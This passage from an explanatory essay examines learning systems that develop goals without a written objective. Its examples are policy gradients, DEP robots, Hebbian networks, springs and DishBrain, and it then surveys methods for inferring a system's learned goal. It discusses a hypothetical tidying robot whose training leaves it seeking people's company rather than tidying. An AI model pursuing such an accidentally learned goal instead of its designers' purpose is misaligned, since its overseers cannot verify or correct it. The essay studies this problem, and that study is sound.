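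In another example, training produces the worst possible policy, whether or not one discounts later rewards when judging it. A single weight sets the probability $p$ of taking the better action in every state, and $\gamma$ is 0, so each choice gets credit only for its immediate reward. In the first state, the better action has the larger immediate reward. In the second, its immediate reward is smaller, but it leads to a later reward of 100. The second state lowers $p$ twice as strongly as the first raises it, so training drives $p$ to zero.

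With one weight there are no pairs to compare, so any smooth rule is the gradient of some function. Here the update is the gradient of $-2p$, so it perfectly follows an as-if objective that is the reverse of what the designers wrote down.

Nota and Thomas also checked the eight policy-gradient methods in a popular software library. All eight leave out the second discount, and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions it. The proof doesn't fully cover all of these methods. PPO, for instance, collects a batch of experience and then takes several gradient steps on a fixed function of that batch. But the update that results when the data change along with the agent need not be a gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward, which is probably closer to how most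 practitioners think of it. Nota and Thomas say that these methods work well in practice and that the reason is an open question.

Training networks against each other also breaks the link with a single function. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each follows the gradient of its own loss, but the combined movement of all the weights generally follows no gradient. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with two players whose losses are opposites. In the simplest version one player controls $x$ and wants $xy$ to be low, and the other controls $y$ and wants it to be high. If both follow their gradients,

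$$\dot x = -y, \qquad \dot y = x,$$

and the pair circles the origin with $x^2 + y^2$ constant, just as the weights did in curl descent. Neither player has a faulty learning rule. The circling comes entirely from putting them together, and no score that depends on $x$ and $y$ improves throughout.

Balduzzi and colleagues split the matrix of derivatives into a symmetric part, which behaves like gradient descent, and an antisymmetric part, which produces rotation. Real games usually contain some of each. They note that without a single objective, progress during training can't be measured directly. In a basic test with a generative adversarial network, ordinary simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, but adding a term that counteracts the rotation made it converge quickly.

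The usual definitions of alignment still apply in all of these cases, because somebody wrote down a reward or a loss for each network. The missing gradient only means that training isn't guaranteed to promote that objective. The tidying robot, by contrast, has only as-if objectives, and these are too easy to find for any one of them to count as the standard.

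## Behaviour that emerges from local rules without a stated goal

Knowing a system's as-if objectives tells an observer little about what the system will do. The alternative is to build one and watch, and researchers have done so with simulated robots, abstract networks, springs and living neurons. Nobody gave any of these systems an overall objective to learn from, although in several cases the designers' wishes got in by another route, such as a table of numbers set by hand. (Hebbian rules that researchers breed by artificial evolution are a different case, because the evolution has an objective.)

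### A humanoid that comes to crawl

Der and Martius (2018), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, tried to produce coordinated movement using only a rule for changing connections, with no reward, task or built-in curiosity. Their robots are simulated with physics software. Each joint has a motor that moves it towards a commanded angle and a sensor that measures the actual angle. The motors give way under force, so the ground or an obstacle can push a joint away from the commanded angle.

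A single layer of connections runs from the sensors to the motors:

$$y_i = \tanh\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j + h_i\Big).$$

Here $x_j$ is the reading of sensor $j$, $y_i$ is the command to motor $i$, $h_i$ is a threshold, and the tanh function keeps every command between −1 and 1. This network can't store a plan or a sequence of moves. Any lasting movement must come from the loop through the body, in which commands move the joints, the sensors measure the movement, and the new readings produce new commands.

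In that loop, the plain Hebbian rule makes a robot freeze. Suppose two joints are at angles 0.6 and 0.8. With some decay to stop runaway growth, the rule drives the weights towards the products of these angles:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If we ignore the tanh, the network now commands exactly the posture the robot is already in. This happens in any posture, so the robot can get stuck anywhere, and nothing in the rule frees it.

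An older variant, differential Hebbian learning, multiplies rates of change instead of activities, so the robot learns nothing from holding still. But it also stops learning as soon as the commands stop changing. Der and Martius get round this with an *inverse model*, which works backwards from a movement to the command that would normally have caused it. In their experiments the inverse model is just a matrix $M$. If $\dot x'_k$ is the rate of change of sensor $k$ a moment after the command, the inferred change in the command to motor $i$ is

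$$v_i = \sum_k M_{ik}\,\dot x'_k,$$

and the learning rule is

$$\tau\,\dot w_{ij} = v_i\,\dot x_j - w_{ij}.$$

This is called *differential extrinsic plasticity*, or DEP. "Extrinsic" refers to the difference between the inferred command and the real one, which includes any effect the outside world had on the joint. If the command to a knee is constant but the ground bends the knee at a rate of 0.3, the differential Hebbian change is 0 × 0.3 = 0. DEP treats the movement as if a command had caused it, so the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a push from outside is enough to start learning.

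The term $-w_{ij}$ makes the weights decay with time constant $\tau$, which was between 0.4 and 4 seconds in these experiments, so the weights reflect only the last few seconds of movement. The simulation also constantly rescales the weights to keep the overall feedback at a chosen strength. In one version, it divides every weight by the overall magnitude of the weight matrix. That requires information that isn't available at any single connection, so this version of DEP is not strictly a local rule.

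The humanoid has 18 motors and roughly human proportions. It starts upright, just above the ground, with every weight at zero and every joint in its central position. It drops onto its feet, then its arms, and ends up face down. The impact and gravity bend the joints slightly, the rule amplifies these small movements, and the hips begin to sway. After a long series of other movements, the robot crawls forward, and the crawl is steady from about four and a half minutes into the published video. A disturbance can disrupt the crawl. This run also used a second rule that slowly shifts each threshold to keep the motors away from their limits, and Der and Martius consider this rule important for such organised movement.

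The simulation contains no randomness, and random trial and error could hardly have found this behaviour. Even with only five possible commands per motor, there are about 3.8 trillion combinations at each time step, and the simulation takes 50 steps a second.

Der and Martius explain the result by *symmetry breaking*. At the start, moving a joint forwards is almost equivalent to moving it backwards, and the rule favours neither. Any movement has to break this symmetry, much as a pencil balanced on its point has to fall in some direction. The body then limits which movements can continue. When the body is on its hands and knees, its lower legs make it harder to crawl backwards, so it mostly crawls forwards.

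The DEP rule can sustain a rhythm for much the same reason that the Hebbian rule sustains a posture. Suppose two joints move so that a plot of one angle against the other traces a circle, advancing 20 degrees per time step. Averaged over a full circle, the products of the velocities form a matrix that rotates any point by 20 degrees. The learned weights therefore move the joints to the next position on the same circle. This argument ignores outside forces, so it applies equally to differential Hebbian learning and can't explain why DEP does better.

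Der and Martius directly compared differential Hebbian learning with differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) on a six-legged robot. Differential Hebbian learning couldn't get started from zero weights, so after 10 seconds they copied in the weights from a DEP run. The robot still couldn't keep moving. A hard shove at 45 seconds made little difference to it, but changed how the DEP robots moved.

DEP has no objective in the weakest sense, since nobody wrote one. Some earlier rules from the same research programme did maximise an explicit quantity, the information that past sensor readings carry about future ones. DEP probably has no objective in the strongest sense either. In a perfectly regular gait, the weights would return to the same values with every stride, as they do on each lap in curl descent. Real gaits are less regular, but Der and Martius report that the weights went through a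 series of values during a single gait.

Birrell, Abdulali and Iida (2022), in *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control*, studied DEP independently of the original group. They describe a four-legged robot that seems to look for a way over a fence and a humanoid that eventually climbs out of a hole, and stress that neither has a built-in goal. Whether such behaviour amounts to a goal that the robot has acquired is a further question. They also note that nobody has solved the equations for DEP's behaviour in general, and suspect that running a DEP system may be the only way to find out what it will do.

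### Four negative numbers

The humanoid's body favours crawling forwards, but the six-legged robot, modelled on a stick insect, is almost symmetrical front to back. In most runs with an unstructured inverse model, it swayed or jumped on the spot. To get it walking, Der and Martius changed the inverse model but not the rule.

In the humanoid, $M$ matched each sensor to its own motor. For the six-legged robot, $M$ also had entries that linked different joints. Suppose the entry from one leg's forward-backward sensor to the next leg's forward-backward motor is negative. When the first leg swings forward, the inverse model infers a backward command for the second. DEP then strengthens connections that would produce such a command, and the two legs tend to swing in opposite directions.

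The first design required this opposition only between neighbouring legs on the same side. Each side has two such pairs, so the design needed four negative entries. It specified no relation between left and right legs, and no speed, direction or order of steps. The robot began to walk within a few seconds. At first the left and right legs moved together, and the hind, middle and front pairs touched down in turn. Then the hind and front pairs synchronised as well. After the front legs got stuck on an obstacle, the robot changed to the tripod gait common in insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

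Besides the four numbers, Der and Martius gave the robot a second copy of 12 joint readings, delayed by 0.2 seconds, and linked the delayed forward-backward readings to the up-down motors so that the legs would move in circles. They had a fair idea of what walking requires and built part of it in. Still, they specified only a few relations between joints, and several distinct gaits satisfied those relations.

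A second design specified a fixed delay between successive legs and opposite movement on the two sides. This produced the tripod gait from the start, and shortening the sensor delay then produced two other gaits. Der and Martius could also save the weights at any moment and run the robot with those weights fixed. Switching between saved sets moved the robot smoothly from one gait to another, so its designers can choose among behaviours after they appear, even if they didn't foresee them.

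### Selfish units that follow Hebb's rule

*Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) studies networks in which a Hebbian rule appears without anyone choosing it, unlike in DEP, where somebody chose the learning rule.

Each unit in their model is in one of two states, $s_i = +1$ or $s_i = -1$. A unit might represent a person choosing between two options or a species with two possible traits. The connection $w_{ij}$ is positive if units $i$ and $j$ do better when they match and negative if they do better when they differ. Unit $i$ has the utility

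$$u_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

and switches to whichever state gives it more, taking the other units as they are. The network settles into a stable state, where no unit gains by switching alone. There are usually many of these, and some have a much higher total utility than others.

The units can also slowly adjust their connections, again only in ways that immediately raise their own utility. When two units are in the same state, $s_is_j = 1$ and a unit gains by raising $w_{ij}$. When they are in different states, $s_is_j = -1$ and it gains by lowering $w_{ij}$. The change therefore always has the sign of $s_is_j$, and with a fixed step size $r$ it is

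$$\Delta w_{ij} = r\,s_i\,s_j,$$

which is Hebb's rule. "Selfish" means only that each change benefits the unit that makes it.

Watson and colleagues list four conditions for what happens next:

1. Units change both their states and their connections to raise their own utility.
2. States change quickly and connections slowly.
3. The network has many stable states to begin with.
4. Outside disturbances make the network visit many of those states before the connections have changed much.

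Without the fourth condition, the network settles into a nearby stable state and stays there. Every change to the connections then makes that state more stable, so the network gets stuck in the first one it found, however poor.

Repeated disturbances randomize the network's states. After each one, the network settles and adjusts its connections slightly. Each visit to a stable state enlarges its *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the network settles there. A basin can grow only at the expense of others. In networks built from many pairwise connections, stable states with higher total utility tend to have larger basins from the start, so the network visits them more often and their basins grow further.

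Watson and colleagues measured improvement by computing total utility with the original connections only, so changing the connections could not by itself raise the network's score.

One test network had 100 units in 20 groups of five, with connections of 1 within groups and 0.01 between them. When all five units in a group are in the same state, each gets a pull of 4 from the other four and at most 0.95 from the 95 units outside, so none gains by switching alone. Each group can settle either way, which gives $2^{20}$ stable states, or about a million. Only two of them, with all 100 units alike, have the highest total utility. The network first reached one of these two after an average of 1,009.8 rounds of disturbance and settling with fixed connections, and 75.9 with slowly changing ones. With the original connections, 0.08% of rounds ended in one of the two best states, compared with 95.8%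 after 150 rounds of changes.

The network generally finds a best state long before it would have reached one by chance, so it isn't just recalling a state it has already visited. The weak connections between groups make any two groups agree slightly more often than they disagree. Hebb's rule accumulates these small surpluses of agreement pair by pair, until the connections are strong enough to make whole groups agree. Watson and colleagues describe this as generalisation, the same ability that lets an associative memory produce new combinations of features it has stored.

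A second network had 120 units with about eight connections each. The connections were set at random to 1 or −1, so many of the units' interests conflicted. After 500 rounds of changes, the network's most common stable state had a higher total utility than 99.56% of the stable states it had reached before the changes.

These experiments used symmetric connections ($w_{ij} = w_{ji}$). Without symmetry, the state with the highest total utility may not be stable, and if it isn't, selfish change can't enlarge its basin. Watson and colleagues conjecture that the system would still tend to settle into better stable states, but they didn't test this. *Scaling up the self-optimization model* (Weber, Koch and Froese, 2022) cites later work that extends the model to asymmetric connections and continuous states. It also reports the same effect in a network of 10,000 units, whereas the largest network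 in earlier studies had 400.

The modellers gave each unit in this model an objective, in the form of a utility, but gave none to the network. The network still has an as-if objective, because with symmetric connections every selfish change of state or connection raises total utility as computed with the *current* connections. The network that receives no disturbances has the same rule and the same as-if objective, but it locks into a poor state, very different from the one the disturbed network reaches.

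### Springs that creep

The later work on "natural induction" removes even the self-interest. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, simulated masses joined by springs that are slightly plastic, as real springs are. A spring held in a stretched position slowly gets longer, and one held under compression gets shorter. If $r_{ij}$ is the current length of a spring and $l_{ij}$ its natural length, then

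$$\dot l_{ij} = \frac{k}{\gamma_m}\,(r_{ij} - l_{ij}),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness and $\gamma_m$ sets how slowly the spring gives way. Each spring responds only to its own stretch, so this is a local rule, and it needs no neurons, utilities or learning mechanism.

The masses quickly settle into an arrangement that balances the forces, usually with some springs still under strain. Buckley and colleagues let the springs of a 15-mass network creep while it rested in one arbitrary arrangement. Afterwards, more than 98% of random starting positions led back to that arrangement. As in the network of selfish units, a system left undisturbed only reinforces the arrangement it happened to settle into.

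They then took 300 masses and repeatedly scattered and resettled them while the springs slowly gave way. The network came to favour arrangements with unusually little strain, measured with the original springs. Over ten runs, the median result was 3.4 standard deviations better than the average arrangement reached with the original springs. In another experiment, rigidly elastic springs encoded the hard mathematical problem of dividing a network into two parts to cut as many links as possible, and the learning took place in a set of weak, creeping springs. Eight of ten runs beat the average result without learning by more than four standard deviations. Both experiments compared the method with simple settling, so we can't tell from these figures how it would do against good optimisation software.

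It is easy to describe this system as if its objective were to minimise elastic energy, because when the masses are held still, the creep exactly follows the energy gradient downhill. But this doesn't explain why the network ends up in good arrangements, since the springs could bring the energy to zero in any arrangement by creeping until none was under strain. The explanation is the disturbances, together with the way the springs connect the masses.

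Buckley and colleagues conclude that natural selection is not the only natural process that can produce adaptation. This conclusion depends on their definition of adaptation, which is getting better at solving a problem with experience. They acknowledge that the process they describe works only if disturbances are rare enough for the system to settle and frequent enough for it to pass through a variety of arrangements. The structure of the problem also has to resemble the structure of the network. They say it is easy to construct problems that this process can't solve.

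In both kinds of network, "better" means a better fit to the constraints in the original connections. If those constraints differ from what the designer wants, the same process will still make the network better at satisfying them.

### Living neurons and a game of Pong

Nobody knows the full learning rule of living neurons. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cultures of brain cells to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The cultures grew on chips covered with electrodes, and most had around a million cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells.

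Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was along the paddle's path, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached. Software compared the activity in two other regions of the chip and moved the paddle up or down, depending on which region was more active.

After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered regular pulses, 100 a second, for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues chose this scheme because they predicted, from the free energy principle, that the neurons would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

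The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Rallies got longer on average in both mouse cultures ($t = 6.15$) and human cultures ($t = 10.44$). The average improvement was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of improvement across sessions for human cultures, and somewhat less for mouse cultures. Chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation driven by random noise served as controls. None of the three improved, and both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than all of them in the last 15 minutes. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, didn't learn either. The simulation moved the paddle the most, so more movement can't explain the longer rallies.

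The statistics are less certain than they look. The 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture aren't independent evidence. The human-cell cultures also started worse than the controls, so some of their improvement was catching up. Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one session to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each time.

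A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures got the full scheme. For others, the team replaced the random pulses after a miss with silence and left out the burst after a hit. The third group got no feedback, so the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the full scheme improved significantly during sessions. In the later period, the cultures with silence also did better than those with no feedback, but by a smaller margin than the full-scheme cultures. All three groups had information about the ball, so information alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

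It isn't clear why the feedback works. Kagan and colleagues favour the free energy principle but call their evidence supportive, not conclusive. Firing became more disordered after silence than after random pulses, yet silence produced less learning, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the principle. A more ordinary explanation, which they also mention, is that regular pulses may stabilise the connections that produced a hit, while random pulses disrupt those that produced a miss. If so, the feedback acts as a crude gating signal, a bit like the tidying robot's button.

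The cultures in the main experiments had no written objective and never received a score, but their wiring to the game came partly from optimising rally length. In a pilot study, an algorithm chose among ways of assigning electrodes to paddle movements based on that length, and the team used its most frequent choice from then on.

Much of the public argument was about the word "sentience" in the paper's title. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most readers take it to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiments didn't test. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers set out to explain why so many scientists had reacted badly to Kagan's paper. A critic writing for The NESS (2022), a sceptics' society, disliked the Pong metaphor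 because the same inputs and outputs could be drawn as hundreds of other things, but he called the claim of sentience far more misleading. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the work exciting but unsurprising, and described the cultures' behaviour as simple circuit responses. The objection to the word seems right, but it doesn't affect the relevant finding, that activity changed in a useful direction when the feedback depended on it.

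A follow-up paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compares DishBrain cultures of mouse and human cells with deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The comparison is useful because the algorithms learn from a reward that their designers wrote down, while the cultures learn from patterns of stimulation whose effect on each synapse is unknown.

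### Why reading the rule is not enough

Der and Martius ran many experiments in which they kept the rule the same but changed the robot's body or surroundings. When they weakened the humanoid's arms, it crawled lower. When they sat it on a stool with its hands fixed to the cranks of a heavy wheel, it moved irregularly at first, then began to turn the wheel steadily. It did this only if the wheel was heavy enough for its inertia to push back on the arms. A person could start or reverse the rotation by twisting the axle, and the robot then kept turning the wheel in that direction. Two robots on the same wheel, one at each crank, synchronized their movements although the wheel was their only connection.

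How the weights are rescaled affects which motors the robot uses, though someone reading the code could easily mistake it for a technical detail. With one scale for the whole network, the robot at the wheel used its arms and left its legs idle, because the arms happened to move more at the start. All the motors tend to take part when each has its own scale.

The starting weights also matter. Birrell and colleagues fed the output of a two-motor DEP network straight back to its input, with no body in between, and used the result to drive a simulated arm. They searched 4,096 sets of starting weights for one that would bring the arm within a centimetre of a target, and succeeded in all 100 trials. The rule was the same each time, although the search did have an objective, the distance to the target. They also discovered that the code for an earlier study had accidentally reset the weights to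 zero near the start of each run. The network produced the same set of rhythms with or without the error, but the error changed which starting positions led to which rhythm.

This means that nobody can approve such a system as aligned by inspecting its learning rule. A written objective doesn't settle what a system will do either, as the maze with red doors shows, but it gives designers something to measure the behaviour against. Without an objective, the evidence has to come from running the system, and it holds only for the body, wiring and surroundings in the test. A new gripper, a slower sensor or a different room could change what the system learns, though no one would think of these as changes to its training.

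The tidying robot shows how small such a change can be. On its first day, a person was nearby at all twenty button presses, and the robot ended with a weight of 0.67 for people and 0.46 for socks. Suppose the designers move the button to a phone app, and the person often presses it from another room, so someone is nearby at only five of the twenty presses. If everything else is the same, the sock weight still ends at 0.46, but the person weight ends at 0.16.

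## When such a system has a goal, and whether it can be inferred

At the end of its first day, the tidying robot had weights of 0.46 for socks and 0.67 for people. Someone who asks what its goal is could mean four things.

Someone asking about the robot's goal could mean the designers' purpose, which is a tidy floor. That purpose would be the same even if the robot never moved. They could mean an as-if objective of the learning rule, such as the total of the two weights, although many other functions would do just as well. They could be asking what each connection did in the past that explains why it is strong now. Or they could mean the learned goal, the outcome that the robot itself steers towards, which with these weights is mostly the company of people.

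To find out whether the robot shares their purpose, the designers need a test that identifies the robot's learned goal without referring to a training objective.

### What a connection is for

Philosophers of biology have long used history to explain what organs are for. According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only the breathing explains why people have noses. The theory also explains how a broken arm can have a function it can't perform, since the function depends on the history of arms, not on what that arm can do now.

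*A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) extends the theory to things that never reproduce. On this account, a trait's function is any activity that helped it reproduce more, or just last longer, than its alternatives. Synapses don't reproduce, but if one outlasts others because of something it does, that activity becomes its function. This can happen within one lifetime, which matters because some brain functions are too new for evolution to have selected them. Garson's (2012) examples in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* include brain areas that help people read or play Tetris.

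The robot's sock connection fits this account fairly well. It led the robot to put socks in the basket, which led someone to press the button, which strengthened the connection. The person connection is less clear. If the robot's approach brought people within reach of the button, keeping people company contributed to the presses and could count as the connection's function. If people walked up to the robot anyway, the connection grew only because they happened to be nearby. It would then have no function, even though it produces the robot's strongest drive. A learned goal can therefore be an accident of training, just as noses only happen to hold up glasses.

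Strictly, it may be that neither connection has a function. Garson holds that a thing has a function only if it was selected over alternatives. This excludes cases like a hose that leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out every scientist who tries to repair it. The leak persists because of this effect, but nobody would call the effect its function. The robot's connections don't compete, because a press strengthens both of them if both features are present. They would compete if the designers fixed the total weight, so that one could grow only if the other shrank.

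This account defines malfunction without a written objective, which is unusual and could be useful. But the standard it uses is the connection's own history, which may have nothing to do with what the designers want or what the robot will do tomorrow.

### Tests for a learned goal

The most obvious test is whether a system reaches the same outcome from different starting points and after disturbances. If the robot still ends up beside a person after someone carries it to another room or blocks a doorway, that is evidence of a goal, but weak evidence on its own, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a nudge.

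*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that the marble fails. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (how it chooses actions in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

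The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

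A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can change each variable in ways the agent can learn about. Without these assumptions, the algorithm may identify agents where there are none.

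The causal test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its actions. They allow for imperfect pursuit by including a parameter $\beta$, which is zero for random choice and large for near-perfect choice. For a single decision among $n$ actions, the score is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\beta(\text{action})\big] - \log\tfrac{1}{n},$$

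where $p_\beta$ is the probability that a pursuer of that goal with parameter $\beta$ would take the action. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. ("Maximum entropy" means that the hypothetical pursuer is as random as its level of success allows.)

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best-fitting $\beta$ is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

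A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could add a minus sign to the score in such cases, but that would not be enough for the tidying robot. Suppose it chooses between a person and a sock and picks the person 80% of the time. With the sign added, it scores 0.19 for people and −0.19 for socks, as if it avoided socks. A choice between a sock and an empty corner would show that it seeks socks too.

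The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of performing its own actions, so the observer has to exclude goals of that kind. Goals that are easy to reach leave little evidence. In a crowded house, random wandering would usually end near a person, so a robot that seeks company would score close to zero for that goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives an extreme case in which a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The paper also discusses a successor to MEG that first estimates what a system is capable of and then compares its behaviour with the best that those capabilities allow. This helps to distinguish a system that can't reach a goal from one that isn't trying to.

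### Four machines

A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees from a cold start or after someone opens a window. Its choice between on and off also gets a perfect MEG score for that temperature. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat by itself as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat.

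In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, that could make this kind of correction itself. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet. Each magnet's position controlled the current its unit sent to the others, and their currents moved the magnet in turn. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a stepping switch changed the unit's electrical settings to new ones Ashby had picked at random, and kept stepping until the magnets settled. If Ashby reversed a connection, so that a current that had pulled a magnet back now pushed it away, the switches stepped through new settings until the machine was stable again.

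So the homeostat passes the causal test without a score or a gradient, using only a limit that triggers random changes. It fits the theorem awkwardly, though, because a random search can end at different settings in identical circumstances, and Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't switch policies for no reason.

The crawling humanoid fails a simpler test. When a person reversed the heavy wheel by twisting its axle, the robot kept turning it in the new direction. If the robot's goal were to turn the wheel clockwise, it would have reversed the wheel again. Its goal could still be to keep the wheel moving in either direction, but nobody has shown that it would find another way to do so if its usual movements stopped working.

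The humanoid also shows that the one-sentence definition of an agent is incomplete. Its weights depend on how its joints respond to commands, so changing the effects of its actions changes how it moves. That makes it an agent under a literal reading of the definition, even though no outcome stays the same while its actions change. A convincing case for a learned goal needs both a stable outcome and actions that change to preserve it.

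The result for the tidying robot depends on how its drives produce movement, which its description leaves open. Suppose it steers by reflex and always turns its wheels towards the nearest person. If someone swaps the cables to its left and right wheels, it will drive away from people and never correct itself. Suppose instead that it records where each command takes it and chooses the command that should bring it closer to a person. It will then recover from the swap after a few wrong turns, and in that case being near people is a learned goal.

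The robot does not seek button presses in either version. If people stopped thanking it for socks, it would keep collecting them because nothing weakens its connections, whereas a robot that wanted presses would stop.

### The network, or the network with its learning rule

The robot with the swapped cables recovered by updating its record of what its wheels do. This update could count as part of how the robot acts or as relearning. If it is relearning, the robot passes the causal test only together with its learning process.

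Kenton and colleagues argue that in conventional reinforcement learning, a policy frozen after training is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They count the training process as an agent, because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

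This answer works because training stops. Their procedure for measuring a policy also depends on this, since the experimenter changes the environment, waits for learning to converge and then observes many trials. But plastic systems may never converge. The humanoid's weights reflect only its last few seconds of movement, so it learns and acts on almost the same timescale. MEG has a related problem, since a score calculated from the tidying robot's whole first day would average over its equal drives in the morning and its clear preference for people by evening.

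Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such questions have no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables to use for judging what caused an action, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. For a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, the boundary could go around the whole network or only its last few layers. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if any change in output qualifies, but not if adapting requires a change in how the system responds to the same input.

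*Discovering Agents* already acknowledges part of this, because its algorithm's results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. A more recent proposal, *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), makes the choice explicit. The experimenter marks off two interacting systems and measures how much randomised changes to each affect the other. The experimenter also specifies the boundary, the scale of observation and the length of time over which to look for effects.

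Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Frame-dependence alone doesn't justify that conclusion, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and people can measure it once they specify the frame. Their better argument is that goals themselves are vague. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and testing each possibility requires a different experiment.

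For a plastic system, the practical solution is to run the tests twice, once with learning switched on and once with the weights frozen. Testing the frozen system alone would miss any goal that exists only while the system is learning. A homeostat with its switches locked won't recover from a reversed connection, so its goal belongs to the machine including its switching mechanism. If the tidying robot still finds its way to people after someone disconnects the button, that goal belongs to the robot's current weights and control system.

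### Separating goals from mistakes

Even with a fixed boundary, inferring goals from behaviour is a problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about machines that try to work out what humans want, but its argument applies to any system that makes mistakes.

1. Behaviour is the joint product of a goal and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including all its biases and errors.
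2. An observer sees only the behaviour. To be generous, suppose the observer knows what the system would do in every situation.
3. Any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the goal and always produces the observed actions.
4. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal.
5. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be.
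6. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than these, because it has to describe the system's particular biases.
7. An observer therefore needs further assumptions about goals or rationality, which observation can't supply.

Suppose the tidying robot goes to people during the day but stays in an empty room in the evening, although people are still at home. One explanation is that being near people is worth 1 to the robot and being away from them 0, and that it makes the wrong choice in the evening, perhaps because its camera works badly in dim light. Another is that being near people is worth −1, and that it makes the wrong choice during the day. A third is that its goal is to do exactly what it does.

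| Supposed goal | Goes to people by day | Stays away in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Be near people | Success | Mistake |
| Avoid people | Mistake | Success |
| Do exactly what it does | Success | Success |

All three explanations predict the same actions at every hour, so further observation can't separate them. Their predictions would differ if an engineer removed the robot's mistakes. A robot that seeks people would then start spending its evenings with them, and one that avoids people would start spending its days alone.

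The first two explanations are also almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner. Adding a minus sign in two places turns a program for the first explanation into one for the second. The third is even simpler, because it needs only a description of the behaviour and an instruction to reward it.

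The fifth premise depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language wouldn't be reasonable, because a reasonable one can express steps like a change of sign briefly. The sixth premise is the weakest, and they argue for it without proving it. They cite experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include many such details. But the problem of opposite goals is serious even without this premise.

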